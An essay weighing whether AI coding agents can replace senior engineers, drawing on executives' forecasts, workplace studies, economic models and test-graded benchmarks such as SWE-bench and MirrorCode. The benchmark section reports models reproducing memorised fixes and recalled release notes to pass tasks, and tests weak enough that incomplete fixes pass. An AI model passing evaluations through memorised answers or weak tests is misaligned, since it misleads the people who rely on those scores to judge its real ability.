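# Can AI Coding Tools Replace Senior Engineers? Task Completion and Engineering Judgement

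## What senior engineers do, and the claim that AI can replace them

Since early 2025, executives at several technology companies have said that AI will soon do most or all of the work of software engineers. The tools behind the claim are coding agents, AI systems that read a code repository (a project's files and their history), edit those files, run commands and tests, and deliver a change with little step-by-step direction. *When AI builds itself*, an account by the AI developer Anthropic of how it uses its own models, describes staff in 2023 still copying code snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Agents that could write and edit whole files arrived in 2025, and current ones run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

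Coding agents now complete many well-specified programming tasks. Task completion means producing a change that meets the stated request, usually as judged by automated tests. A senior engineer is someone an organisation trusts with open-ended problems and their consequences, largely because of their engineering judgement. Engineering judgement means deciding whether to build something, what to build, how to build it and what risk to accept when the request leaves these questions open. Whether agents can replace senior engineers depends on how much of the job is judgement, how well agents exercise it, and what "replace" means.

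### What the executives said

In an early version of the claim, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would "probably" have an AI that year that could act as "a sort of midlevel engineer that you have at your company". Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* presented this as AI that can replace such engineers, though Zuckerberg did not mention replacing anyone in the sentence it quoted. He was more careful on Meta's earnings call of 29 January, according to the transcript in *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’* (Steiner, 2025). He expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer. This was a forecast about AI's skill, and it concerned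 a rank below senior engineer. On the same call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that technical roles would drive the company's headcount growth that year.

By January 2026, Meta was planning to replace people with AI. According to Reuters (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, the company's leaders drew up a reorganisation in which agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, overseen by smaller, "talent-dense" groups. In planning exercises, executives looked at shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta carried out one round of layoffs in May and dropped its plans for a second. Reuters found internal data suggesting that agents were not delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for, but staff were also in open revolt and investors were asking what the AI spending had achieved, so the decision to drop the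 second round is not clear evidence that the agents fell short. In July, however, Zuckerberg conceded that work on agents was going more slowly than he had hoped, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made several forecasts that are easy to confuse. Early in 2025 he said that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. He has since given the window as three to six months, but Fortune (2026) put it at six to nine in January. The magazine judged the forecast largely right for Anthropic but wrong for software as a whole, because AI was then writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses, though that share was rising.

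His next forecast covered much more than code. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, in a session that dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026, Amodei said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he prefaced this with "I don't know" and described engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code but edit what the model writes and "do the things around it". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the stage, agreed that coding is among the easier kinds of work to automate because its output can be verified. He thought it much harder for a model to come up with the right question. He was speaking of science, but the point also applies to engineers who have to work out what a vague request means.

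In February, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. Amodei's twelve months end a few weeks later, in January 2027.

Amodei gave the most useful statement of what he does and does not claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also in February. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* he complained that people had heard his 90% forecast as a prediction that the world would need 90% fewer engineers, and he laid out a scale to show how far apart the two are:

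- The model writes 90% of the lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion".
- The model writes all of them.
- The model does 90% of engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
- The model does all of today's tasks. Engineers would still have jobs, he thought, because they would move on to higher-level work.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%. He expects this too, but put no date on it.

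Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense, and that line counts are a poor measure of productivity. Amodei agreed, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The two figures measure different things, possibly at different times, and Amodei's is a guess. Still, the gap between them is wide enough to be a good reason not to use the volume of code to measure how much engineering got done.

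Both men also have a commercial interest in such forecasts, since Anthropic earns money from coding agents and Meta has spent enormously on AI. They could still be right, and Amodei was roughly right about the share of code that AI would write at his own company. But Patel also objected that an engineer's work includes things like long memos about where a project should go. Amodei answered that such memos are "part of the job of the company" and not of the engineer, though he allowed that design documents are part of the engineer's job. Defining the job more narrowly makes it easier for a forecast that AI will do all of it to come true.

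### What the job contains

Work on a software team usually starts with a ticket, a short written request, and ends with a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged into the project. In open-source software, a maintainer is responsible for the project and decides which changes to merge. Companies grade engineers by how much of the work from ticket to merged change those engineers can handle on their own. Titles vary, but "staff engineer" is a common one for a rank above senior.

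*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper named after the "L7" grade that some companies give staff engineers, compares the work given to junior and staff engineers. A junior engineer usually gets a well-defined problem and a request for a patch. A staff engineer gets a request like "make this faster" or "migrate this safely", and much of their value comes from working out what the ticket leaves out.

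A junior engineer's ticket might ask for an optional phone number field in the customer table and specify a test that the change must pass. Someone whose ticket says only to migrate the whole table safely has to find out which other programs read it, what happens to orders that arrive during the move, how to restore the old table if the new one fails, and who needs a warning. Heiner and colleagues give the example of a migration that changes the database's structure correctly but deletes records, without asking for confirmation and with no way to undo it. That migration would pass a test that checked only the new structure.

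Research on how engineers spend their days suggests the same, although the best-known studies predate coding agents. *Today Was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,971 survey responses from Microsoft developers about how they had divided their time. It confirmed earlier findings that developers spend little of their time on development. Meetings and interruptions took up much of their time, but these were unproductive mainly when people were trying to code and were useful during planning and specification. *What Makes a Great Software Engineer?* (Li, Ko and Zhu, 2015) drew on interviews with 59 experienced engineers across 13 Microsoft divisions to identify 53 attributes of great engineers. Many concern how a person makes decisions and deals with colleagues. Both studies rely on engineers' accounts of themselves or their peers at a single company.

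*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider set of such studies. Aleti and colleagues report that much of an engineer's day goes on agreeing what the software should do, studying the specifications, checking and looking after existing code, working with the other people involved, and writing down why the team chose a design.

Agents can do some of this work too, such as reviewing code and writing documents, and time spent outside the code editor does not always involve judgement. But the time studies show that a tool could write every line of code and still leave a large part of the working day unchanged.

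In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), the engineer Alex Ewerlöf grants that creating code has become much cheaper, but says that maintenance, reliability, security and the ability to handle growth make up most of the cost of running software at scale. He bases this on experience and gives no figures. He also names kinds of software that nobody needs to read before using, such as personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation, where a mistake does little harm. Mistakes are far more serious in software for hospitals, banks and aircraft makers. The amount of senior judgement that a piece of software needs therefore depends on what happens when it fails, and a solo developer and a bank's engineer can honestly report opposite experiences with the same agent.

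### A slow page

Much of a senior engineer's judgement goes into weighing designs, debugging systems someone else built, and deciding what not to build. An invented example shows all three. The page where an online shop's customers see their orders takes four seconds to load. A product manager files a ticket: "The orders page is slow. Can we cache it?" Caching a page means keeping a copy of the finished result and serving that copy on later visits instead of building the page again. Heiner and colleagues include almost the same request, "Can we safely cache this?", among their examples of what engineers receive.

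An agent could add a cache within minutes, write a test that confirms a second visit loads in a tenth of a second, and open a pull request. That would complete the task as stated.

**Weighing designs.** The simplest cache keeps one copy for each web address. Every customer's orders page has the same address, so the second visitor sees the first visitor's orders. Keeping a separate copy for each customer closes that leak but gives up most of the speed, because a copy now helps only a customer who comes back before it expires. If one visit in five is a return of this kind, the average load takes

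0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.22 seconds,

and four visits in five are as slow as before. Keeping the copies for longer catches more returns, but then a customer who cancels an order may go on seeing it as active. The shop could delete a customer's copy whenever an order changes. That works if the engineer finds every piece of code that can change an order, including whatever the warehouse and the refunds team use. Which design is best depends on how often customers return, what an out-of-date order costs the shop and how much upkeep the team can afford, and the ticket mentions none of these.

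**Debugging an unfamiliar system.** Suppose nobody has yet looked into why the page takes four seconds, and the people who built it have left. The engineer who inherits it finds from the server's logs that the page was fast until March and has since been slow only on weekday mornings. During those hours the database is mostly waiting, because a nightly export for the accounts department locks the orders table while it runs. The export has grown along with the shop and now runs until eleven in the morning. Working back from symptoms to their cause like this is called root-cause analysis. Amodei told Patel that he hears few complaints about agents being unfamiliar with a codebase, since a model can take in the code by reading it. That may well be right, but reading the code would not be enough here, because the export's growing running time shows up only in the live system's records.

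**Deciding what not to build.** Once the engineer changes the export to read from a spare copy of the database, the orders page loads in half a second, and so does every other page that was waiting for the same table. The shop does not need a cache. The product manager gets a small change somewhere else and an explanation, and the team has no cache to maintain for the next five years. Automated tests are a poor measure of this kind of decision. The test in the agent's pull request requires a second visit to load in a tenth of a second, so the cache that leaks orders would pass, while the repair that makes a cache unnecessary would fail because the page still takes half a second.

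### Three meanings of "replace"

People who argue over whether AI can replace senior engineers often mean different things by "replace", and evidence for replacement in one sense may be irrelevant to another.

At its upper end, Amodei's Davos forecast is that the agent will do every part of the job. Aleti and colleagues propose a similarly broad standard for calling an agent a software engineer: it must handle work beyond coding, such as requirements and design, while information is still incomplete; plan and use tools outside code; coordinate and negotiate with a team; and respect human values and constraints, justifying its decisions and supporting human oversight. This is a proposed definition, so it cannot show that agents fall short. Testing the claim would require evidence on each activity, preferably from work that starts with vague requests and continues for months on one system.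 The claim is false if agents keep failing at even one essential activity, so success at any single activity, however striking, is only weak evidence for it.

Ewerlöf objects to full replacement for a reason that does not depend on how well AI performs in tests. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, he argues, so a person has to be accountable for what it ships, and people cannot take responsibility for what they do not understand. If he is right, some human who understands the system has to stay, but a company might keep one such person where it used to have five.

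The second thing people mean by "replace" is that an agent can do enough of the work for a company to need fewer senior engineers for the same output, without doing anyone's whole job. Economists call this substitution, and it is closer to what Meta was planning. How many jobs it removes depends on how much software the company then wants. If agents let each engineer produce 20% more, the top of Amodei's February estimate if applied to individual engineers, the same output takes 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the staff, a cut of a sixth. If the company wants 20% more software, it needs everyone it has. Amodei described a similar choice in May, when Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that companies can "do the same thing with less resources", which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity". An agent may even complement senior engineers, raising the value of their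 work, if easier coding leaves a company with more designs to weigh and more systems to keep running. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI passes some threshold of ability.

Finding out whether AI lets companies employ fewer senior engineers requires experiments that measure how much time agents save, records from companies that use agents, and data on hiring and pay, because benchmarks cannot settle the question. The hiring and pay data are hard to interpret, since a company can lay people off for several reasons and cite only AI.

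Less experienced people could also do senior work with an agent's help. At the shop, a junior engineer might ask an agent for the cache, and the agent might warn that customers would see each other's orders and suggest finding out why the mornings are slow. The shop would then have senior judgement at a junior's salary. The number of engineers need not fall, but the extra pay for experience would shrink. Evidence for this would come from comparing juniors who have agents with seniors who do not, on open-ended work, and from any change in the gap between their wages.

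Such a comparison would also have to check whether the juniors notice when the agent is wrong. Ewerlöf suspects that people who do not read an agent's output are the most confident in it. He has no data for this, but researchers could test it by giving engineers with different levels of experience the same flawed pull request, such as the cache that leaks orders, and counting how many approve it.

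## Why completing tasks may not add up to doing the job

A coding agent could complete every ticket a team writes and still save only the time the team used to spend completing them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that recent "AI layoffs" had other causes, make this point the core of their theory. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning. Executing means design and implementation. Delivering means testing, verification, integration and maintenance, and answering for the result. The layers are kinds of work rather than phases, so an engineer may do all three in a morning. All three require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the environment in which the software runs.

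The argument rests on these premises:

- Coding agents have compressed execution and left the other layers largely as they were.
- Deciding resists automation because it involves users' needs, market signals, an organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a given decision, that decision no longer gives any company an edge, and the value of human judgement moves up to harder ones. Software keeps growing more complex, so the process has no ceiling.
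- Delivering resists automation because teams must answer for what they ship. Today's agents are too unreliable for anyone to ship critical code without understanding it. If that changes, people can still choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better AI alone will not overcome the resistance of the outer layers, and that even instant, perfect execution would now change little.

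### How much faster execution can save

Suppose execution takes up 30% of an engineer's week and agents make it ten times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before and execution now takes 3%, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37.

If execution takes 30% of an engineer's time, even an agent that executed instantly would multiply output by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Jones and Tonetti build a similar limit into an economic model in which the scarcest task holds back output, however plentiful the others become.

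The result depends heavily on the 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2019 survey of Microsoft developers, which found that earlier studies had put coding at anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. The ceiling is about 1.10 at 9% and about 2.56 at 61%. They also cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If execution had been about 26% of the work, making it eight times faster and changing nothing else would produce a 30% gain. That fits the theory well, though releases vary in how much work they contain and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

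The formula also assumes that the other 70% of the work takes as long as before. If engineers have to check much more code and the time spent delivering rises from 35% to 52.5% of the old week, the gain falls from 1.37 to about 1.10.

Even so, a gain of 37% is large enough that a company could maintain its present output with 73% of its engineers. *Software Engineers Are Not Horses* (dr0l3, 2026) argues that displacement would require AI to clear every bottleneck in producing software and demand for software to have a ceiling. Those are conditions for needing no engineers at all, whereas needing fewer depends on how strongly demand responds to price (its elasticity). Suppose engineers' time is the only cost and prices fall in line with it. The number of engineers is then multiplied by 1.37^(elasticity − 1), so employment falls by about 15% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by about 17% if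 it is 1.5.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe the price elasticity of demand for software is well above one. They point out that the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, while people can eat only so much. In their view, this is why mechanisation eliminated most farm jobs but decades of better tools did not do the same to software jobs. This is good evidence about the past, but it does not establish what the elasticity will be after another large fall in price.

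### Does the conclusion follow?

The sandwich protects less of a senior engineer's judgement than it seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the middle layer. At the shop with the slow orders page, choosing between two caches would count as execution. Tracing the delay to the accounts department's export would count as maintenance, which is part of delivering. However, Fortune (2026), describing a slide from Narayanan's July keynote at a machine-learning conference, put debugging in the middle too. Only refusing to build the cache is clearly deciding. If weighing designs takes judgement, there is reason to doubt either that the middle is as compressed as Narayanan and Kapoor say or that judgement is safe from compression.

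The premise about deciding also has a gap, because human judgement can keep moving up to harder decisions only while people make those decisions better than AI does. Growing complexity guarantees that there will be new decisions, but people won't necessarily be better at them. If AI matched people at every level, a company's edge would have to come from something else, such as its customer data or capital. The argument therefore depends on people remaining more capable than AI, although it was supposed to work without that assumption. Many engineers also do work that gives no company an edge, such as keeping a payroll system running.

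The premise about accountability is stronger, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly base it on a collective choice. A law that requires a person to answer for a bank's software would hold however capable agents became. But one such person might be enough, which is also a problem for Ewerlöf's similar argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison illustrates this problem. They expect engineers to become like crane operators, with agents doing most of the cognitive work, but a crane lets one person control work that once took a whole crew.

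Their argument shows that an agent's ability alone will not determine whether companies keep engineers, but its claims about how many they keep mostly describe how firms and laws work now.

### Essential and accidental complexity

Narayanan and Kapoor find a deeper reason why deciding might stay hard in a classic essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are inherent in the interlocking data, relationships and algorithms that a program has to get right in any programming language. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages and slow machines. High-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the hardware, had raised productivity at least fivefold by removing accidental difficulties. But by the same speed-up arithmetic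 as before, removing all the remaining accidental difficulties could not bring a tenfold gain unless they took up more than nine-tenths of the effort.

Brooks wrote that the hard part of software, its essence, is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He gave several reasons why it is hard. Software has few repeated parts, so its complexity grows faster than its size. It has to conform to institutions and other systems that people designed without any common principle. It changes constantly, and it has no natural diagram like a building's floor plan. Above all, clients do not know what they want.

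Brooks expected no breakthrough from AI, but the AI he had in mind was speech recognition and systems of hand-written rules. He drew on the computer scientist David Parnas to argue that a person who wants a program written automatically must usually specify the method of solution, not just the problem. That argument has not lasted, because coding agents now take a description of the problem and choose the method themselves.

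More importantly, essential work need not be done by people. Brooks counted designing and testing the conceptual structure as essential, and agents do some of both. An agent that can read a whole repository may also be better placed than a person to find all its loose ends. That would ease the burden of understanding that, for Brooks, made staff turnover a disaster. Reading the repository helps much less when the relevant facts lie outside it, such as a tax rule that is about to change or unwritten practices in a warehouse. It cannot help with a requirement that nobody has formed yet, and Brooks thought clients could not specify a modern product exactly until they had tried some versions of it.

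In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, published in early 2025, the programmer Dave Thomas (pragdave) describes how companies tried for decades to build software in phases, each refining the specification from the one before, so that small misunderstandings at the start grew into large ones. A 1995 survey by the Standish Group found that companies cancelled almost a third of their projects and finished only one in six on time and on budget. Thomas fears that people who hand vague wishes to an AI will repeat the experience. But the industry dealt with the problem by taking small steps and looking at the result of each, and with agents, small steps take very little effort.

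### A program as a theory in its builders' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build, which he called a theory, and that the code is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way, and can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

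Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had built it, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and group A's advice, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have ruined its simplicity. Members of group A saw the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it ineffective.

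Any of those additions might have passed its tests. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work, but only someone with the theory can tell which of them fit the design. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that nobody can revive the theory from documents alone. He also thought companies were wrong to treat programmers as interchangeable parts.

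An agent that reads the whole repository is in group B's position, and often has no group A to ask. But the example counts less against agents than it first appears. The compiler's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so a more thorough reader might not have missed them.

Naur's argument in principle is also weaker now. He held that having a theory of a program depends on recognising similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, such as those between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. In 1985 that seemed to exclude computers, which followed rules that people had written. Computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. So the argument may still rule out writing a program's theory down as rules, but it does not rule out a machine acquiring that theory.

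*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Naur's. Coding agents retain nothing from one session to the next, so a program's theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect, run and test it. Agents also learn by running code. Across 29,260 recorded runs from one researcher's own projects, about a quarter of the lines of code were probes, which an agent runs to find something out, such as what an outside service sends back. An agent with access to the shop's live database could use probes to discover the export that locks the orders table.

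Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot run as code. Programmers can put them in comments, but no test fails when a comment goes out of date. However, *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats well-written prose as a highly effective way to convey a program's theory.

In an earlier experiment, *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), Claude Code built a working coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. This is close to Naur's advice to throw away a dead program's code and solve the problem afresh. However, this is an easy case because a language model wrote the specification, and a basic coding agent is a small program that does not have to fit around a warehouse, a refunds team and an accounts department.

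Companies can write down much more than they do, and they now have a better reason to, since every later agent can use a note that busy colleagues might never have opened. But it is hard to know what to write. Someone documenting the shop's orders page would have had no reason to mention the accounts export until the export slowed the page down.

### When the quality of each step multiplies

The speed-up arithmetic counts hours and ignores how well anyone uses them. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, offers a way to include quality. He named his model after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production consists of several tasks, and a worker's quality at a task is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker performs it. Leaving capital aside, the expected value of the product is its full value multiplied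 by all the qualities:

value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose that deciding, executing and delivering each have a quality of 0.8, so that a project keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of its potential value. A better engineer who raised deciding to 0.9 would add 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4 percentage points. If an agent raised execution to 0.99, the same improvement in deciding would add 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 7.9 points, about 24% more than before. Good judgement would be worth more because less of it would be lost to poor implementation. If the agent instead lowered execution to 0.6, the improvement in deciding would add only 4.8 points.

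Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. The economist Alex Imas explains the mechanism in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the hours it gets. Take three tasks, each with a quality of 1 when the worker splits the time evenly, so that output is 1. (Quality here is a level relative to that starting point, and it can exceed 1.) A machine takes over execution at quality θ. The worker now has half the week for each remaining task, which raises both to 1.5, and output becomes

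θ × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25θ.

Output therefore rises whenever θ is above 0.44. The firm can gain even if the machine executes less than half as well as the engineer did, because the engineer concentrates on deciding and delivering.

This argument is weak because it assumes that a senior engineer's work improves in proportion to the time spent on it. An extra afternoon helps a lot if the engineer has not yet looked at the server's logs, but very little once they have found the fault. The benefit also disappears if they spend the afternoon checking the agent's code.

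The model also does not imply that workers' jobs will stay safe. Imas points out that a firm that automates one task out of twenty still needs the worker for the other nineteen, whereas automating the last remaining task saves the entire salary. The incentive to automate is therefore strongest when few tasks are left. One of his readers inferred that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. If so, rising pay for senior engineers would be poor evidence that their jobs were secure.

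### The case for automating judgement

A model may be able to learn judgement. Companies have years of design documents, review comments and incident reports, many of which record a situation and what an experienced engineer decided to do about it. Naur himself compared learning a program's theory to learning to write or play an instrument, where the student practises under supervision. Training a model on corrected decisions is at least similar. Brooks thought the most powerful contribution of rule-based AI would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best.

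The main obstacle to learning engineering judgement is poor feedback. A test can show within seconds whether code works, but a company may need five years to learn whether a cache was worth maintaining, and it seldom finds out how the alternative would have turned out. This makes judgement slow and hard to learn, but still learnable, since people learn it from the same poor feedback and from far fewer cases than a model could study. Only tests of judgement can show how far models have got.

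Cheap code can also replace some judgement with trial. Brooks recommended rapid prototypes because they attack the essential difficulty, by letting clients find out what they want. With agents, the shop's team could build three versions of the orders page in a day and measure them for a week instead of arguing about them. If deciding had taken 35% of the old week and prototypes halved it, the earlier gain of 1.37 would become

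1 / (0.175 + 0.03 + 0.35) ≈ 1.80.

So faster execution can reduce the amount of judgement work, which the simple arithmetic assumes can't happen. The method suits choices whose results show up quickly and whose failures do little harm. It doesn't help with deciding whether to run a migration that might delete customers' records.

A company may even hand over decisions that its engineers still make better than AI, because doing so can reduce the checking people have to do. In the model from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a person has to check the result of any step that AI performs alone, but when AI performs several steps in a row, the person checks only the last.

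Suppose an engineer can choose a design in an hour. An agent proposes one instantly but is right 80% of the time, and each check takes an hour, so getting a good design from the agent takes 1/0.8, or 1.25 hours, on average. The engineer is faster at this step, but handing it to the agent still shortens the whole job. If the engineer chooses the design and the agent implements it, the agent is right 90% of the time and checking takes another 1.11 hours on average, for a total of 2.11. If the agent does both steps before a single check, it is right 72% of the time, and the whole job takes 1/0.72, or 1.39 hours, on average.

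The tool no longer saves time if reviewing a finished change, including its design, takes two hours instead of one, because the time needed then rises to 2.78 hours. The saving therefore depends largely on whether a reviewer can spot a bad decision in the finished change faster than a good engineer could have made the decision. A quick review might not catch the cache that shows customers one another's orders.

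Demirer and colleagues also find that improvements in AI may have little effect until longer chains become worthwhile, at which point a firm reorganises abruptly. This weakens forecasts that extend the present pattern, including Narayanan and Kapoor's. In data on many occupations, the steps that AI performs cluster together more than they would by chance. This is consistent with the model, but it does not show that people gave up steps they were better at.

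Finally, a company could have one senior engineer direct many agents. If five seniors each spend 30% of the week on execution and the rest on deciding and delivering, together they do 1.5 person-weeks of execution and 3.5 of deciding and delivering each week. Agents that execute ten times faster would reduce the total from 5 person-weeks to 3.65, which four people could handle. For one person to handle it, the company would also have to cut the deciding and delivering from 3.5 person-weeks to 0.85, or by about three-quarters.

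Some of that work would disappear as the team shrank, because part of it is keeping colleagues informed. Cutting a team from five people to two reduces the number of pairs who may need to talk from ten to one. Agents would have to take on the rest of the work, and someone would have to supervise them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Simon Willison, a prominent developer, is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising agents. The number of agents one senior engineer can direct depends on how often the agents' work needs close review. Even if agents never became reliable enough to work alone, they could still improve enough for one engineer to do the work of two or three.

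## Benchmarks graded by automated tests

Most published figures on coding agents' abilities come from test-graded benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks graded only by hidden automated tests. These benchmarks mainly measure the execution layer of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich. In under three years, AI went from resolving about one in fifty real bug reports to rebuilding whole programs, work that would take a person weeks.

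### How SWE-bench turns an old issue into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users file bug reports and feature requests as "issues". They turned 2,294 of these pull requests into tasks as follows:

1. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests.
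2. They took the project as it stood before each change, added only the new tests and ran them. Then they added the rest of the change and ran the tests again. A pull request stayed in the set only if at least one test went from failing to passing.
3. They gave the model the text of the issue and the old code, but neither the tests nor the human fix.
4. They applied the model's patch and ran the tests. The model succeeded only if the tests for the issue now passed and the tests of existing features still did.

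In one of these issues, from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the login code searches the database for a user even when nobody has supplied a username. The human fix is two lines that make the function exit early in that case. A model's patch can look quite different and still pass if it behaves as the tests require.

The average issue is 195 words long and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, but the average human fix changes only 33 lines. In about 60% of tasks, only one test checks whether the issue is fixed. A median of 51 other tests check that existing features still work. Passing therefore shows that the code gives the expected results in the tested cases, but not that it handles other cases correctly or that the next programmer will be able to understand it.

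The first filter also creates a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Maintainers reject many requests, and none of those became tasks. Because maintainers had already decided that every change in SWE-bench was worth making, an agent that never questioned whether a request was worth building would lose no points for it.

### Rising scores and faulty tests

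The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or 4.8% when it was given the files that the human fix had changed. The task was harder than it is for today's agents because the model had to write its patch from a selection of files without running any code.

In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to remove unfair tasks and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

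OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool show type information, but its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One such task was based on a human change that fixed three separate issues, but the model was given only one of them.

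The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, so the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond 80.9%.

The leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. SWE-bench's projects are public, and models train on public code. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix from memory. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced fixes or the exact wording of tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the issue alone. In one of them, its written reasoning used information recalled from Django's later release notes. The research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

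OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%).

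Some of the flaws were familiar, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, which can all cause good work to fail. But the engineers also found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

These audits do not invalidate the rise in scores. The top model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Even if those included all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, it also passed 338 of the other 482, or 70%. But at least 105 of its passes must have been on broken tasks, where a pass may mean that the tests were weak, or that the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. A difference of a few points between two agents on such a benchmark therefore means very little.

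### Rebuilding whole programs

The largest completed jobs with published costs come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agent is given a program it can run, but not the source code. Using documentation and some example tests, it has to write a new program that prints exactly the same output. It has no internet access, and an average of 34% of the tests are hidden so that it can't just store the right answers. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

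One of the 25 target programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, or between 37 cents and $3.14 per estimated hour of human work, assuming a 40-hour week. The best versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, for an obscure command that edits dates, so the task is not quite solved under the benchmark's rule.

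Another run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI mentions it to show how large a budget it allows, and does not present it as a completed task.

At the benchmark's launch in mid-2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to the benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The 56% score predates Anthropic's newer models.

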